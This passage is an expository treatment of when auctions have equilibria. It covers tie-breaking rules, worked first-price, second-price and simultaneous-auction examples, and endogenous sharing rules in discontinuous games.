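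If ties go to the bidder with the higher value, both bidding 1 is an equilibrium. Bidder 1 wins and gains 1, and Bidder 2 could win only by paying more than 1. *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions in discontinuous games* (Bich and Laraki, 2017) also describes an approximate equilibrium when a coin toss breaks ties, in which Bidder 2 bids 1 and Bidder 1 bids slightly more.

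The coin does not rule out an exact equilibrium in mixed strategies. Let Bidder 1 bid 1, and let Bidder 2 bid at most $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{2-b} \quad \text{for } 0 \le b \le 1.$$

Bidder 2 thus bids exactly 0 half the time. Any bid $b$ above 0 and up to 1 gives Bidder 1 an expected payoff of $(2-b)/(2-b) = 1$. A bid of 0 gives only ½, because a coin toss decides the winner when both bid 0, and a bid above 1 gives less than 1. Bidder 2 cannot gain by changing bids either, because beating Bidder 1's bid of 1 would cost more than the object is worth to Bidder 2. Bidder 1 always wins at a price of 1, the same outcome as when ties go to the bidder with the higher value.

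### A first-price auction with no equilibrium

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2002), in *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information*, give an example in which mixing does not help. Two bidders have independent types $t_1$ and $t_2$, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The object is worth

$$5 + t_1 - 4t_2 \text{ to Bidder 1} \quad \text{and} \quad 5 + t_2 - 4t_1 \text{ to Bidder 2}.$$

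When a bidder's type is higher, the object is worth more to that bidder but less to the rival, whose value falls by a larger amount. The object is always worth at least 1, so a bid of 0 never loses money.

We can show in four steps that this auction has no equilibrium when a coin breaks ties.

*Higher types bid at least as much, unless they never win.* A bidder's type affects the expected payoff only through $t_i$ times the chance of winning. Higher types therefore choose bids with at least as high a chance of winning, so any types that never win are the lowest ones. Nobody pays more than they need to for a given positive chance of winning, so among types that sometimes win, higher types bid at least as much.

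*Ties have probability zero.* Suppose both bidders bid $b$ with positive probability, and let $m$ be Bidder 2's average type when bidding $b$. A type $t$ of Bidder 1 who bids $b$ could win all these ties by bidding slightly more, or lose them all by bidding slightly less. One of these changes is profitable unless $5 + t - 4m = b$. At most one type satisfies this equation, and a single type has probability zero. If $b = 0$, bidding less is impossible, but bidding slightly more is profitable.

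*One bidder's lowest bid has positive probability.* The two bidders cannot both have types that never win, because someone has to win when those types meet. Let Bidder 2 be a bidder without such types, and let $c$ be the lower limit of Bidder 2's bids. The object's average worth to the winner is highest if the higher type always wins, and it is then 5 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 4⅓, so $c$ is at most 4⅓. Suppose Bidder 2 bids $c$ with probability zero. A bid slightly above $c$ then beats only types near 0, against whom the object is worth nearly 5 or more. Every type of Bidder 1 can thus earn at least some fixed positive amount, and bids too close to $c$ win too rarely to earn it. So Bidder 1 always bids above some $c' > c$. But then Bidder 2's types that bid below $c'$ never win, which contradicts the choice of Bidder 2.

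*That leads to a contradiction too.* Suppose Bidder 2 bids $c$ for all types below some $\tau > 0$. These types sometimes win, and ties have probability zero, so Bidder 1 must bid below $c$ for all types below some $\sigma > 0$ and above $c$ for the rest. Types below $\sigma$ never win. They could beat Bidder 2's types below $\tau$ by bidding just above $c$, and since this must not be profitable,

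$$c \ge 5 + \sigma - 2\tau.$$

A type $t$ of Bidder 1 slightly above $\sigma$ bids more than $c$. Bidding a little closer to $c$ would lose only against types of Bidder 2 above $\tau$, and against them the object is worth at most $5 + t - 4\tau$, which is less than $c$. The lower bid is therefore better. The same holds for every bid above $c$, so type $t$ has no best bid. The only remaining case is that $\sigma = 1$ and Bidder 1 never wins. Then $c \ge 6 - 2\tau \ge 4$. But Bidder 2 always wins, and the object is worth only about 3 on average to a type near 0.

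### What happens on finer and finer grids

If the seller accepts only finitely many bids, Milgrom and Weber's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. With bids in whole cents, in one equilibrium both bidders bid 3.50 for types below 17/33 (about 0.515) and 3.51 for higher types. The table gives the expected payoffs against a rival who follows this rule, with the highest in bold.

| Bid | Type 0 | Type 17/33 | Type 1 |
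|---|---|---|---|
| 3.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.50 | **0.121** | **0.254** | 0.379 |
| 3.51 | −0.137 | **0.254** | **0.621** |
| 3.52 | −0.520 | −0.005 | 0.480 |

No type gains by bidding 3.52 instead of 3.51, because the higher bid adds wins only against high-type rivals, and the object is worth less than the price in those cases.

With a step of $d$ instead of a cent, the cutoff is $(0.5 + d)/(1 - d)$. As $d$ shrinks, the cutoff approaches ½ and the two bids merge at 3.5. On every grid, a high type always beats a low type, but in the limit they tie and a coin toss picks the winner regardless of type. Each type $t$ then wins half the time, and the object it wins is worth $3 + t$ on average. Types below ½ lose money and would rather bid less, while types above ½ would rather bid slightly more.

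For private values, the limit argument worked because a bidder who sometimes loses a tie at a bid below their value gains by outbidding the rival. In this auction, outbidding the rival also wins ties that a low type is better off losing. Better-reply security fails for the same reason. Along the grid equilibria, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/16. Against a rival who always bids about 3.5, however, a bidder can secure at most 1/8, which they get by bidding slightly more when their type is above ½. The theorems on monotone equilibria with interdependent values do not apply either, since they assume that a rival's higher type never makes the object worth less.

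The 2002 paper originally claimed that no tie-breaking rule that ignores types could produce an equilibrium in this example. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2004) credit Andreas Blume with a counterexample in *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"*. In it, Bidder 1 wins all ties and Bidder 2 always bids 3.5. Bidder 1 bids 3.5 with types of at least ½ and, for instance, $3.5 - 0.1t_1$ with lower types. The lower types always lose, but their bids stop Bidder 2 from bidding less. If Bidder 2 lowered the bid, it would first lose to types near 0, and those are the types for which the object is worth most to Bidder 2.

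Blume's strategies also yield an approximate equilibrium when a coin flip breaks ties, provided Bidder 1's high types bid 3.501 instead of 3.5. No bidder can then gain more than 0.001 by deviating. Bich and Laraki prove a general existence result for mixed approximate equilibria in two-player auctions with interdependent types and values.

Jackson and colleagues restore the original claim by changing the auction slightly. With probability below 1/200, the seller has two items and draws a random number between 0 and 6. Every bidder who bid more than that number gets an item for free. Raising a bid now always increases the chance of getting an item, so higher types bid at least as much as lower types, even if they would otherwise never win. This rules out Blume's falling bids, and the modified auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores types.

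### Signals about a rival's value

An auction can lack an equilibrium even when values are private rather than interdependent. Fang and Morris (2006), in *Multidimensional private value auctions*, study bidders who know their own value and also see a noisy signal about the rival's. A construction firm, for example, may have heard how busy a competitor is. The values are independent, and each is either low or high.

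Fang and Morris show that a first-price auction has exactly one equilibrium if both signals are equally accurate. They also claim that, for almost all parameter values, no equilibrium exists if one signal is more accurate, even when ties go to the bidder with the higher value. This second claim is incorrect. Its proof assumes that a bidder with the high value always bids more than the low value, but under this tie-breaking rule a bid equal to the low value beats a rival with that value.

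Suppose values of 0 and 1 are equally likely, Bidder 1's signal is right three quarters of the time, and Bidder 2's signal is uninformative. If ties go to the bidder with the higher value, the auction has an equilibrium in which bidders with value 0 bid 0 and those with value 1 mix as follows.

| Bidder with value 1 | Range of bids | Probability of bidding at most $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1, "rival is low" | 0 to 1/7 | $\frac{30}{7(1-b)} - 4$ |
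| Bidder 1, "rival is high" | 1/7 to 13/28 | $\frac{10}{7(1-b)} - \frac53$ |
| Bidder 2 | 0 to 1/7 | $\frac{3b}{1-b}$ |
| Bidder 2 | 1/7 to 13/28 | $\frac{5}{7(1-b)} - \frac13$ |

Bidder 1 bids exactly 0 with probability 2/7 after the signal "rival is low". Every positive bid up to 13/28 gives a high-value Bidder 2 an expected payoff of 15/28. After "rival is low", Bidder 1 expects a payoff of 3/4 from any bid up to 1/7 and less from any higher bid. After "rival is high", Bidder 1 expects 15/28 from any bid between 1/7 and 13/28 and less from any other. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's theorem also guarantees an equilibrium for other signal accuracies and probabilities, because values are private, there are finitely many types and ties go to the higher value.

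If a coin toss decides ties, however, this auction has no equilibrium. Bidders with value 0 still bid 0, so a bidder with value 1 would rather bid slightly above 0 than tie with them, and the bids of both high-value bidders must start just above 0. With such a bid, a high-value Bidder 2 wins only against a rival with value 0 and earns ½, so the highest bid must be ½. To keep Bidder 2 indifferent, a high-value Bidder 1 must bid up to 1/5 after "rival is low" and between 1/5 and ½ after "rival is high". After "rival is high", Bidder 1 earns ½ from a bid of ½, and earns the same from a bid of 1/5 only if a high-value Bidder 2 bids at most 1/5 half the time. But then, after "rival is low", Bidder 1 earns 4/5 × 7/8 = 0.7 from a bid of 1/5 and 0.75 from a bid just above 0, and so would not bid as high as 1/5.

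The missing condition is a continuous distribution of values, which the limit argument needed to rule out ties.

Fang and Morris argue that continuous values would not solve the problem, because a bidder's best bid may fall when the signal about the rival rises. Suppose a bidder has value 10 and the rival is equally likely to bid $x$ or $x + 4$. Bidding just above $x + 4$ always wins and earns about $6 - x$, while bidding just above $x$ wins half the time and earns about $5 - x/2$ on average. When $x$ rises past 2, the lower bid becomes more profitable, so the best bid drops from about 6 to about 2. Reny and Zamir likewise give a private-value example suggesting that monotone equilibria require one-dimensional signals. But the limit argument for continuous private values does not need monotone strategies, so an equilibrium still exists if types have a joint density, though it may not be monotone.

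### Second-price and English auctions

In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is an equilibrium if values are private. *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions* (Jackson, working paper 2005, published 2009) adds an unknown component, common to all bidders, to the private values.

For example, suppose two bidders compete for an object that is worth $0.6t_i + 0.4q$ to bidder $i$. The private part $t_i$ is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The common part $q$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each bidder knows their own $t_i$ and, with probability 0.999, also learns $q$. A coin flip breaks ties.

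This auction has an equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. Jackson excludes such equilibria by requiring bidders either to all use the same strategy or to avoid weakly dominated bids. Under either requirement, a bidder who knows $q$ must bid exactly what the object is worth.

Consider a bidder with $t_i = 0$ who has not learned $q$. The object is worth 0 or 0.4 to her, so she bids between 0 and 0.4. Suppose she bids 0.06 or more. If $q = 1$, an informed rival bids at least 0.4, and she gains nothing by winning at that price. If $q = 0$, she sometimes beats an informed rival with private part 0.1 and pays 0.06 for an object worth nothing to her. Uninformed rivals are too rare to make up for this loss, so she must bid less than 0.06.

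At bids below 0.06, she can face only two kinds of rival. One is an informed rival with $t_j = q = 0$, who bids 0, so she pays nothing and gains nothing by winning. The other is an uninformed rival with $t_j = 0$. She learns nothing about $q$ from beating this rival, so the object is worth 0.2 on average and she wants to win at any price below 0.06. The uninformed rival reasons the same way, so each would have to outbid the other with certainty, which is impossible.

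Jackson proves the result for any number of bidders and any mixture of private and common parts, provided that uninformed bidders are rare enough and the steps between private values are small enough. The result also holds for English auctions, where the price rises until one bidder remains. A symmetric equilibrium exists when values have only a private part or only a common part. When they have both, a higher bid from a rival is not always better news about the object. For example, a bid of 0.06 can come from someone who knows that $q = 0$, while a lower bid can come from someone who knows nothing about $q$.

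Two conditions of the positive theorems fail here. Values are not private, and each bidder's information has two dimensions, so we cannot rank types from worse to better. When Jackson wrote, it was not known whether continuous distributions would restore an equilibrium. He thought ties might be hard to rule out, because a bidder may not want to beat a rival whose high bid reflects only a high private component of value.

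### Making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution

Leo Simon and William Zame proposed a different response in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules* (1990). Bich and Laraki's *A Unified Approach to Equilibrium Existence in Discontinuous Strategic Games* (2012) reports that Simon and Zame argued that "payoffs should be viewed as only partially determined" when the economic problem does not settle them.

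In Simon and Zame's example, two psychologists choose offices along a highway that runs from 0 to 4, and clients go to the nearer office. One must locate in California, from 0 to 3, and the other in Oregon, from 3 to 4. The Oregon psychologist always does best at 3. The Californian wants to be as close to 3 as possible, but at 3 itself the two split the clients equally, and the Californian's share drops from nearly 3 to 2. So the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. If the Californian instead gets 3 and the Oregonian 1 when they tie, both locating at 3 is an equilibrium.

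Simon and Zame proved that every game with compact metric strategy sets and bounded, measurable payoffs has a mixed equilibrium if the payoffs are suitably redefined at the points where they jump. The new payoffs at each such point must be a weighted average of the limits that payoffs can approach as strategy profiles converge to that point.

With private types, a tie-breaking rule that depends only on the bids may not be enough for an equilibrium to exist, as the modified first-price auction shows. Jackson and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the players also report their types and the tie-breaking rule can use those reports. Players pay nothing to report, and reporting truthfully must be optimal for them.

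In the original example, each bidder only needs to report whether their type is above ½. Both always bid 3.5. If one reports "high" and the other "low", the bidder who reported "high" wins. Otherwise, a coin flip decides. This reproduces the limit of the grid equilibria. A bidder who reports "high" instead of "low" wins an additional half of all auctions. In those auctions, the rival's type averages ½ and the object is worth $3 + t$, so the bidder wants to report "high" exactly when $t$ is above ½. Bidding more than 3.5 would earn $t - ½$, which for every type is less than truthful reporting earns.

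Jackson describes a similar fix for the second-price example, which is to break ties in favor of a bidder with the highest private part. An uninformed bidder with $t_i = 0$ can then bid exactly 0.06 without winning a worthless object in a tie with an informed rival whose private part is 0.1.

One objection is that the seller has to announce the rule before the auction, but the cutoff of ½ depends on the distribution of types and on how types affect values, which the seller may not know. Jackson adds that an equilibrium of this kind is fragile, because it exists only under particular tie-breaking rules, and that its properties are hard to work out when ties matter. He also doesn't think it is enough to point out that real auctions have finite grids, because almost all useful results about bidding come from models with a continuum of bids, and if equilibrium disappears in the limit, we should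 ask how robust the grid equilibria are.

With private values, the choice of tie-breaking rule does not affect the equilibria under Jackson and Swinkels's conditions. If the rule gives ties to the bidder with the higher value, the seller can also implement it without knowing the distribution of values. Bich and Laraki cite Maskin and Riley's method, in which the tied bidders enter a second-price auction, where they have no reason to misstate their values.

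### Simultaneous auctions for several items

Online marketplaces such as eBay often sell related items in separate auctions. If bidders choose all their bids at the same time from a finite grid and have finitely many types, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. A limit of such equilibria may not be an equilibrium itself, for a reason that does not arise with one item.

Suppose two bidders compete for two items, A and B. Either item is worth 1 to each bidder, and a second item adds nothing. Bids are multiples of a small step $d$, and a separate coin toss breaks any tie for each item. In one equilibrium, Bidder 1 bids $d$ for A and 0 for B, and Bidder 2 does the opposite. Each gets one item and gains $1 - d$. As $d$ shrinks, all four bids approach 0. At that limit, both items are tied and each bidder loses both tosses a quarter of the time, so each bidder's expected payoff is only ¾. Either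 could get almost 1 by bidding slightly more for one item, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

Raising every tied bid would not help, because a bidder who already has A does not want to pay for B. Even with private values, whether a bidder gains from winning a tie depends on what else they win. A tie-breaking rule that gives A to Bidder 1 and B to Bidder 2 would make bids of 0 an equilibrium, but separate coin tosses cannot guarantee that split.

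Pure equilibria are rare in simultaneous first-price auctions. When values are known, a pure equilibrium corresponds to a Walrasian equilibrium, as Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012) note in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*. In a Walrasian equilibrium, prices are such that every bidder gets a bundle they most prefer and unsold items are free. None exists if, for example, one bidder values A and B together at 3 but either alone at 0, and another values either item at 2 and has no use for a second. If the first bidder gets both, the prices add up to at most 3, so one item costs at most 1.5 and the second bidder wants it. If the second bidder gets an item, the other adds no value for either bidder, so it must be free. The second bidder's item must then also be free, or they would prefer the other one, and at those prices the first bidder would take both.

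Feldman and colleagues prove that every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the first-price version achieves at least half of the greatest possible expected total value. They assume that bidders' valuations are independent and that no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts. The theorem does not prove that an equilibrium exists. Bichler and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew whether auction games with continuous types and bids have an equilibrium in general. They also cite a proof by Yang Cai and Christos Papadimitriou that finding an exact equilibrium in certain simultaneous auctions is hard for PP, a class of problems that is at least as hard as NP and includes deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true.
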